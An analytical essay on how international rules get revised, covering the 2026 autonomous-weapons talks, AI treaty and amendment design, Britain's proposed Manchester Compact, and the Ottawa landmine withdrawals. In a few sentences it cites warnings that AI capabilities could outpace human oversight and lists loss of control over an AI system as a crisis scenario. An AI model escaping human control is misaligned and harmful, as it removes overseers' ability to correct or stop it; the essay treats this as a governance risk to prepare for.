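An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with a separate protocol for each kind of weapon, began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus.

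The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Most governments replied that those laws were not written with automated targeting in mind. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. If all 98 are parties to the CCW, they make up 77% of its membership, which would meet a two-thirds rule.

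Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the main proposal through the week.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
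| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Nearly all the concessions came from the majority. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had sent no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The other delegations had to either weaken the text or leave without an agreement.

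The result goes slightly further than the previous mandate. In 2023 the parties asked their expert group to "consider and formulate" a set of elements for an instrument. The group now has 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument itself. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward", which seems to overstate the change. The parties will decide whether to make the text binding only after it is drafted, and a single objection can again prevent that.

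Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that its supporters will have to pursue it outside the CCW. There are precedents. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on an arms trade treaty, and the UN General Assembly adopted it by vote five days later. Governments also negotiated bans on landmines and cluster bombs outside the CCW, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined them. An autonomous weapons treaty without these countries would leave out some of the armies most likely to use such weapons, though it might still influence manufacturers and allies.

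### Six doublings

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures length by the time a skilled person would need, and rates each model by the length at which it succeeds half the time. At that rate of doubling, task length would grow considerably during each of the following procedures.

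| Procedure | Duration | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period for objecting to a new EU computing threshold | 3 months | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| EU postponement, from proposal to effect | 8 months | 2.2 | About 5 times |
| Driverless car amendment, from adoption to effect | 22 months | 6.1 | About 70 times |
| New mandate on autonomous weapons | 24 months | 6.7 | About 100 times |

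If a treaty conference adopted an amendment when AI models could manage one-hour tasks, models might manage 70-hour tasks by the time the amendment took effect. Any wording based on what AI could do at adoption, such as a list of capabilities or a test score, would probably be out of date by then.

The comparison has limits. A delay of the same length would allow six doublings now, but AI was improving more slowly between 2020 and 2022, when governments were waiting for the driverless car amendment. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and models that handle tasks 70 times as long are not necessarily 70 times as dangerous or useful. The trend may also slow.

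Some rules can remain relevant despite fast progress. A requirement that a person must always be able to stop a system would need no new wording after six doublings, though it might become much harder to meet. The 2026 regulation on automated driving, which compares a system with a competent human driver, should also remain relevant.

The weapons talks have gone on for twelve years without producing a text for governments to ratify, so a faster procedure for bringing amendments into force would not have helped.

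### Acting early or waiting

In a 2025 book that Chesterman reviews, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that AI governance is urgent because "we may not have many future chances" to get it right. This is one side of the Collingridge dilemma, since companies and ministries will build around whatever rules and habits exist now. In a November 2026 letter to the prime minister, the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, gave another reason to act soon. It warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it called this warning highly uncertain (quoted in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

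But early rules can be bad. Chesterman cites the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, under which, read literally, people could be jailed for sharing a password with their spouse. Early AI rules may also be weak, and later negotiators may copy them, as Rabitz expects. Chesterman objects mainly to the word "we", because power is split between a few companies, which decide what to build, how quickly and with which safeguards, and governments, which control markets and infrastructure. They may all have little reason to use that power for a common purpose.

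The case for waiting is that governments still know too little. Chesterman notes that acting too soon can hold back useful work or drive it to more permissive countries. He thinks the United States fell behind in stem cell research after restricting it in 2001. Some opponents of new rules also deny that existing rules leave a gap, as Russia did in Geneva.

But conditions keep changing while governments wait. Chesterman gives the example of social media, where governments are struggling to deal with harms after two decades of inaction. With AI, companies' own practices may become the installed base that later rules have to accommodate. Waiting also makes sense only if uncertainty about the technology eventually shrinks. If each new generation of models raises new questions before researchers have answered the old ones, there may never be a good time to regulate.

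The choice is less stark if early rules are easy to correct. The OECD got its first definition wrong, in a sense, and replaced it without much difficulty. If every copy of that definition had been in a treaty that could be amended only by unanimous agreement, the same mistake could have lasted for decades.

### Doubts about a preventive treaty

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht doubts that governments will agree on a meaningful treaty before advanced AI causes trouble. The United States can regulate its own companies without foreign help, so it has little to gain from a treaty. Checking compliance could give outsiders access to models and training methods that both the United States and China guard closely. Other countries have little leverage over either government.

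He adds that governments keep changing their minds about what kind of problem AI is. EU officials began the AI Act as a technical law about products. When AI became a prominent political issue, their leaders reopened compromises the officials had already reached, and the Act nearly failed. Negotiators of a global treaty could expect several such shocks before they finished.

Leicht still expects governments to reach narrow agreements after a shock has aligned the main powers' interests. He compares these to the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, which included China and Russia and addressed one danger from one country. He concedes that the deal did not last.

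The ozone treaty is a partial answer to his doubts, since governments signed it before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole. But it restricted a few chemicals made by a few companies, and those chemicals gave no country a military advantage. A stronger reply is that American interests may be changing. Chesterman saw signs of this in mid-2026, when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview prompted concerns about cybersecurity. If the United States comes to see other countries' advanced AI as a danger to itself, it will have something to gain from an agreement, though compliance would still be difficult to check.

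### Texts ready for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the British think tank Chatham House in March 2026, share much of Leicht's diagnosis and focus on remedies. They want governments to prepare "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks before a crisis. The frameworks would include agreed limits on unacceptable risks and be divided into modules that leaders could adopt separately. Governments would also decide in advance which events should trigger emergency powers, and give their AI safety institutes a formal role in the response.

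Wilkinson and colleagues draw their evidence from past crises. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and new international rules on bank capital. The 2017 WannaCry attacks, in which malicious software locked computers around the world, led governments to strengthen their cybersecurity agencies. The researchers find that such responses work best when institutions, expertise and monitoring are already in place, and they treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning.

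They also cite the Chernobyl disaster, but it is a less encouraging example than they suggest because the conventions that followed it added little to existing practice. That supports their advice to prepare better texts in advance, but it also means that even a very large disaster may not persuade governments to accept strong supervision.

Another objection is that some crises may leave no time for a response. Wilkinson and colleagues include loss of control over an AI system among their scenarios, and the people most worried about that doubt that governments would get a second chance. A prepared text could also be written for the wrong crisis. A draft about financial market failures would help little after an attack with an engineered virus, so there is good reason to prepare several short drafts.

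Leicht recommends much the same preparation, with short proposals that exhausted leaders could adopt at two in the morning. He worries that they might sign a bad agreement, and cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning. Its negotiators sidelined expert advice because voters wanted to punish Germany.

### Definitions that a majority could change

One draft treaty tries to combine a firm purpose with flexible details. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for halting the development of superhuman AI. Its revision clause, *Article XIV*, sets up two procedures:

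- The staff of a new agency can change specific definitions and methods if a majority of its executive council agrees.
- Changes to the treaty's purposes or voting rules need an amendment. At least a third of the parties must support considering it, and then every party must accept it.

Suppose the treaty has 120 parties and a council of 15. Eight council members could approve a new definition, but an amendment would need the support of 40 parties to be considered and then acceptance by all 120. If the council recommends an amendment, any party that doesn't respond within 90 days is counted as accepting it, but a single rejection defeats it. Under the 1968 road traffic treaty, a third of the parties must reject an amendment to defeat it.

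The 90-day rule closely follows the one that the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 uses for technical changes. The parties first changed that convention's lists of chemicals in 2019, when they added the Novichok nerve agents. The design can therefore work, though the lists had gone unchanged for more than twenty years.

A rule that is easy to update is also easy to weaken. Suppose a treaty bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations. As algorithms improve, eight council members could lower the limit to 10²³ to keep the ban effective. The same eight could raise it to 10²⁷ to please their companies, and the ban would then cover hardly anyone, with its stated purpose unchanged. *Article XIV* requires an amendment for "fundamental revisions", but somebody would have to decide when a new limit defeats the treaty's purpose. The EU's postponement is a real example of this risk, since lawmakers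 can use the same eight-month process to correct a law or to delay it.

One remedy would be to require a larger majority for loosening a limit than for tightening it. Another is the ozone treaty's double majority, which stops one group of countries from rewriting the limits alone. Either would protect the limits but could deter governments that fear being unable to relax them later. *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for new AI organisations, lists as open questions whether to decide by consensus or majority vote and how to update an organisation's mandate.

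### The Manchester Compact

Britain now wants to put these choices to the G20. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
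- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement does not specify whether the compact would be binding or how governments could revise it. The G20 works by consensus and usually produces political commitments, so the most likely result is soft law. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. The two countries would probably agree only to weaker wording, as the United States and Russia did in Geneva.

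Company cooperation also matters. In the exchange he published, Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI for safety work, and asked whether the laboratories would accept the principles. Burnham answered that some people in the laboratories were worried and had told him that governments needed to intervene. That is encouraging, but accepting a particular inspector is harder than asking for rules in general.

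The compact's four aims contain no numbers or lists of capabilities, so they should not go out of date quickly, but they are too vague to judge whether a company has complied. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain will take over the presidency. If those standards are used to judge compliance, whoever can revise them will largely decide what the compact requires.

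Britain is putting this agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law of its own, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports. It therefore has no such law to defend in the negotiations and can later write one that matches the result. Other governments may do the same. The G20 borrowed the OECD's principles within a month in 2019, so a hastily written phrase in the agreement could soon appear in national laws, which are much harder to change.

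## What the cases share and where they differ

OECD members replaced their first definition of AI about a year after chatbots became popular, while network operators are only about halfway through leaving IPv4 after 36 years. The other six cases fall between these two in speed of change.

| Rule | Year set | First serious pressure | Procedure for change | Route taken | Years elapsed | What changed |
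|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPv4 addresses | 1981 | 1990 | Engineers publish a standard, and each network decides | Layering | 36 so far | Partly substance: about half of users have IPv6, but nearly all still need IPv4 |
| Driver rule in the road treaties | 1949 and 1968 | 2014 | 1949: two-thirds must accept. 1968: silence counts as consent | 1949: reinterpretation. 1968: amendment | 8 for the 1968 treaty | Substance, for governments that had read the rule strictly |
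| Telecommunication Regulations | 1988 | 2006 | A special conference, then acceptance by each state | A new version beside the old | 9 for states that joined, 20 so far for the rest | Mostly form |
| US role in the root zone | 1998 | 2003 | A decision by the US government | The contract expired | 13 | The US role ended, but the same organisations run the list |
| Missile agreement's limits on drones | 1987 | 2013 | Consensus of 35 members | Reinterpretation by one member | 7 | Substance for American exports, while the text is the same |
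| 14-day embryo limit | 1979 | 2016 | National laws or guidelines | None yet in Britain | 10 so far | Nothing in British law |
| Ozone treaty | 1987 | 1987 for CFCs, 2009 for HFCs | Consensus or a double majority, with ratification for new chemicals | Adjustment and amendment | 3½ for CFCs, 9 for HFCs | Substance |
| OECD definition of AI | 2019 | Late 2022 | Agreement of all members | Amendment | 1 | Substance, though modest |

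The years run from the first serious pressure for change until the change took effect, or until December 2026 if it is unfinished. Most other AI rules are too new to compare, and governments have not yet agreed on any rules for autonomous weapons.

Older rules were not consistently harder to change. IPv4 was only nine years old when engineers started planning its replacement, yet the switch has taken the longest of these changes. The driver rule in the 1968 treaty was 46 years old when governments proposed the first specific amendment, and they finished changing it eight years later. How much people have built around a rule seems to matter more than its age.

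### Five possible conditions for revision

Five conditions might explain why some of these rules changed and others did not: a procedure that treats silence as consent or requires only a majority, losers who are few or compensated, a workable substitute, a powerful state willing to act alone, and a shock that comes when a proposal is already prepared. The table below lists the two road treaties separately because their outcomes differed.

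| Rule | Silence or majority suffices | Losers few or paid | Workable substitute | Powerful state acts alone | Shock meets proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPv4 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Half replaced |
| Driver rule, 1968 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Revised |
| Driver rule, 1949 | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | Never amended |
| Telecommunications | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | Split in two |
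| Root zone | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Revised |
| Drones | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Revised by one member |
| 14-day limit | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | Unchanged in Britain |
| Ozone | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | Partly | Revised repeatedly |
| OECD definition | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Revised |

Some of these entries are debatable, but meeting more of the conditions clearly does not guarantee that a rule will change. IPv4 meets three of the five and is still in use almost everywhere, while the 1968 driver rule fully meets only two and changed in eight years.

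### Voting rules

The best evidence that voting rules matter comes from two proposals on driver assistance with almost the same sponsors. One passed under a rule that counted silence as acceptance. The other needed 64 written acceptances and has received none.

An easy voting rule does not guarantee change, however. The British Parliament could extend the 14-day limit by an ordinary majority but has not. In Dubai, a majority adopted a new telecommunications treaty but could not bind the states that refused it. The ozone treaty also allows majority votes, but its parties have apparently never held one on the treaty's limits, so its success is weak evidence that an easy voting rule matters.

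International rules can change even when the voting rule makes it hard to revise them. Any OECD member could have blocked the new definition of AI, but none had much reason to.

Voting rules probably matter most when many governments are indifferent, as with the road treaties, and less when governments care enough to stay out of a new agreement or keep the subject off the agenda.

### Losers who are few or paid

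Of the five conditions, having few losers or compensating them best matches whether a rule was changed. In the three cases with many uncompensated losers, nobody changed the rule for everyone it governed. States split over the telecommunications treaty, the United States changed the drone rule only for itself, and the 14-day limit is still British law. Four of the six rules with few or compensated losers were revised.

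IPv6 has spread slowly even though almost nobody opposed the new addresses. A lack of opposition does not help much if people lose nothing by waiting, and the internet's engineers had no penalty to impose like the ozone treaty's trade bans.

The EU's postponement of its AI rules is another exception. It took only eight months, even though nobody compensated the job applicants and others who have to wait for protection. These people are scattered, and most of them probably don't know that the rules would have helped them. So the number of losers may matter less than whether they can block the change. Developing countries, by contrast, could have stayed out of the ozone treaty, which gave richer countries a good reason to pay them.

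This condition is also easy to apply in a circular way, by concluding that nobody lost by a change because nobody objected to it.

### Substitutes

Some kind of substitute was at least partly available in every case, including those where the rule did not change. Comparing the cases therefore cannot show whether a substitute matters.

The ozone treaty provides better evidence because its parties ended most CFC use quickly but still allow halon in aircraft. A substitute is probably close to necessary for a rule that restricts a useful product.

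Having an alternative available is not enough to change a rule. Engineers had a complete specification for IPv6 in 1998, and several official bodies have proposed replacing the 14-day limit on embryo research with a 28-day limit.

Some workarounds reduce the pressure to replace an old rule. Address sharing made IPv4 tolerable, and commercial contracts let telephone companies ignore the accounting rules in the 1988 treaty.

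### A powerful state acting alone

The United States acted alone on the root zone and on drones, and in both cases it got most of what it wanted. But it was changing its own contract and its own export licences, which it already controlled. When it ordered its agencies to adopt IPv6 by 2008, adoption across the rest of the internet hardly changed.

The condition is not necessary, since governments revised the ozone treaty, the 1968 road treaty and the OECD definition together. A change by one state also does not bind the others. The other 34 members of the missile agreement still apply the same text to drones.

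Powerful states have been better at blocking shared rules than at rewriting them. Russia and the United States, for example, kept the other parties to a weapons treaty from agreeing to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons.

### Shocks

According to Rabitz, one version of path dependence predicts punctuated equilibrium, in which only a strong shock can interrupt long periods of stability. The root zone case fits this fairly well, since the United States announced its withdrawal from oversight nine months after the Snowden disclosures.

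Shocks do not explain other cases well. The 1968 treaty and the American drone policy did not need one. The discovery of the ozone hole helped produce the first limits on CFCs, but governments kept tightening them at scheduled meetings.

IPv6 is the clearest exception, because hardly anyone had it even a year after the central pool of IPv4 addresses ran out. Arguably this was not much of a shock, since engineers had predicted it for twenty years and address sharing softened the effect. But if a shock has to be an event that people cannot work around, it is hard to identify one until afterwards.

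Chernobyl was clearly a shock, and governments already had a proposal of sorts in the existing voluntary standards. They responded mostly by turning those standards into law. A shock may therefore speed up the adoption of whatever text is available without making it more ambitious.

### Larger samples of treaties

The eight cases may be unusually hard to change. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, examined a random sample of international agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. According to the book's opening chapter, *(Re)discovering the continent*, the sample comes from the UN Treaty Series, where governments register their treaties, and includes agreements between two states as well as agreements among more.

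| Feature | Share of agreements |
|---|---|
| Fixed duration, economic agreements | Over 80% |
| Fixed duration, environmental agreements | Just over half |
| Withdrawal clause | 70% |
| Escape clause | 19% |
| No fixed duration, withdrawal clause or escape clause | About 6% (13 agreements) |

An escape clause lets a state set aside an obligation in difficult circumstances without leaving the agreement. Koremenos argues that details such as notice periods and approval requirements stop states from abusing these clauses, so flexibility can help an agreement last.

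An expiry date can also make an agreement possible. In negotiations over the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large export quotas, while many African producers expected their own output to grow. A limited term let both sides accept quotas they could renegotiate later. In an earlier article, *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos tested this reasoning on a random sample of agreements and found that states use fixed durations more often when they are more uncertain about the future.

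None of the treaties among the eight cases has a fixed expiry date, unlike the typical agreement in the sample. But an expiry date does not guarantee change. The United States planned to give up its role in the root zone by September 2000 but kept it until 2016.

Figures on how often governments change their agreements are much rougher. *(Re)discovering the continent* reports that in 2013, 500 agreements entered into force and governments modified another 248. Almost 200,000 agreements and updates were in force, so there was about one modification for every 800 of them. The rate per agreement must be higher, because the total includes earlier updates. The figures also do not show how many proposals failed or how many of the modifications were important.

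### Whether norms die

Norms without a treaty text are harder to sample. Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, used six case studies to examine why some challenges abolish a norm while others only limit it. They found that challengers contest a norm by breaking it when the norm is not part of an international negotiating system.

The American drone policy is roughly consistent with this. The missile agreement has regular meetings, where the United States negotiated for more than two years before changing its own interpretation. However, Panke and Petersohn studied successful challenges, so their cases can suggest how norms disappear but not how often, since the sample excludes norms that survived every challenge.

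In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz argue that five norms are not dead, though other scholars consider them dead or dying. Four prohibit the use of force, torture, mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare, and the fifth requires a formal declaration of war. Percy and Sandholtz argue that compliance rises and falls, and that states often create exceptions to a norm without rejecting it.

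Part of this dispute is about what "dead" means. Suppose half of all governments practise torture but all of them deny it. A count of violations would suggest that the norm is failing, while the denials would suggest that governments still expect others to condemn torture. Both kinds of evidence are useful, but someone at risk of torture has more reason to care about the violations.

### Five states leave the landmine treaty

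Some governments recently abandoned a weapons rule much faster than any treaty in the eight cases changed. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, which 122 countries signed in 1997, bans landmines that go off when a person steps on or disturbs them. No country left it until 2025, according to HillNotes' *Executive Summary* (2026) of a paper on the treaty's future.

In March 2025, ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawing from the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland's prime minister did the same in April (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). All five governments cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine. According to MAG, a mine-clearing charity, the three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, with Finland due to follow on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. The last withdrawal was due eleven months after the first recommendation and four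 years after the invasion.

The Ottawa mine convention is easy to leave. A state doesn't need anyone's consent and only has to explain its reasons and give six months' notice, half the default period in the law of treaties. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Mine Convention Withdrawals* points out that the treaty was never an irreversible commitment.

However, a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) explains that the five states left while they still lawfully could. The clause was meant to keep states from dropping the ban just when it mattered, but it also gave governments that feared war, such as Estonia's, a reason to leave early, because waiting for an invasion would have been too late.

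Ukraine was already in that position. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, arguing that nobody could have foreseen its circumstances when it joined. This is a weak legal argument, because the treaty exists to restrain the use of mines in war. Responsible Statecraft's *What use is a mine ban treaty* adds that in 1997 negotiators rejected a proposal to allow suspension during a war with a country outside the treaty. At a December 2025 meeting, members affirmed that the treaty does not allow suspension.

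Leaving together also reduced the political damage. Urbonaitė (2026) interviewed Lithuanian policymakers, military officials and security experts for *Security over Stigma*, and concludes that acting as a group made withdrawal look like a legitimate response to danger. Lithuania had also tested the reaction in 2024, when it decided to leave a similar treaty on cluster munitions. Responsible Statecraft, which supports the landmine ban, thinks other countries learned from the muted response of Lithuania's allies that leaving had few consequences.

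Mines had not become much more useful. The heads of four Nordic Red Cross societies, writing for the ICRC, quote the Finnish government's admission that the military significance of mines was "largely the same" as before Finland joined. They also report that military leaders in Estonia and Latvia said shortly before the withdrawals that they did not need these mines. The Red Cross societies are campaigning for the ban, but the Finnish admission comes from the government's own case for leaving. Another motive, according to Delval and Rogers, is that announcing the decision publicly may help deter Russia.

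### How much of the landmine norm survives

The Ottawa Treaty's formal membership has fallen only slightly. It had 166 members before the withdrawals, and 3% of them withdrew. Lebanon has joined since, and MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) puts the membership at 162. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in total. If one of these governments wanted mines again, it would have to buy or make new ones, as Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to do.

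The record is much worse among the countries with the most reason to want mines. Seven of Russia's neighbours had joined the treaty, not counting its ally Belarus. Five have left and Ukraine has tried to suspend the treaty, so only Norway still fully accepts the ban. Some members of parliament in Norway, Denmark and Sweden also want their countries to withdraw.

The use of mines follows a similar pattern. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) summarises the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which found new use by Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran. Of these five, only Ukraine belongs to the treaty. The report also found evidence of new mines near the border between Thailand and Cambodia, both members, but could not confirm who laid them. Nearly all the governments that remain in the treaty therefore seem to obey it, though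 most are not facing an invasion.

The same report counted 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020. The total is a poor measure of the norm's strength because it includes victims of mines laid in earlier wars and of other unexploded weapons.

The norm is also losing influence over countries outside the treaty. The United States never joined, but for decades it made little use of these mines. Abramson reports that the United States sent some to Ukraine after a decision in late 2024, and that a December 2025 directive from the defence secretary lets commanders use certain banned types anywhere in the world.

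The remaining members have defended the rule only cautiously. In their final report they expressed "regret" over the withdrawals, wording that New Zealand and four Latin American countries considered too weak. Almost all members are staying and a few countries still join, so an expert quoted by DW seems to go too far in arguing that the departure of European democracies "completely undermines the meaning" of the treaty in Asia and elsewhere. But Urbonaitė's suggestion that states under threat reinterpret such norms is too mild a description of governments that plan to manufacture a weapon they had renounced.

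The norm will face a better test if the five states begin producing anti-personnel mines. The Baltic states plan to lay them only if fighting starts. If they keep to this plan and limit the danger to civilians, part of the norm will have survived outside the treaty. If Norway or Sweden leaves without a new threat, the norm will be weaker than the treaty's membership suggests.

### Limits of the comparison

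The eight cases probably make international rules look harder to change than they are. They are well known, often because people complained about them for years. Rules that officials update without an argument are much less likely to attract scholars or journalists. Hardly anyone could name one of the 248 modifications that governments made to treaties in 2013, for example.

Some of the apparent decline in norms may also come from researchers looking for it. Deitelhoff (2013) observes that researchers in the 1990s concentrated on how norms emerge and spread, but later became more sceptical and described many of the same norms as eroding.

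Reinterpretation is especially easy to miss. The United States announced its new reading of the missile agreement, but a government can also start approving sales it used to refuse and tell no one. Researchers who rely on published texts would then record no change, and those who rely on complaints might miss it too.

The conditions also tend to occur together. The root zone had few losers, a substitute, a powerful state and a shock, so we cannot tell from its history which of them mattered. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and the comparison's nine rows cover at most nine. The two road traffic proposals are a valuable comparison because so much else was the same, although the members of the two treaties read the driver rule differently.

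Hindsight also makes a proposal look more workable after governments have adopted it, and a disaster look more like a turning point if a treaty followed. A fairer test would take a random sample of treaties, record every proposal to change them, including those that failed, and have researchers judge the five conditions without knowing which proposals succeeded.
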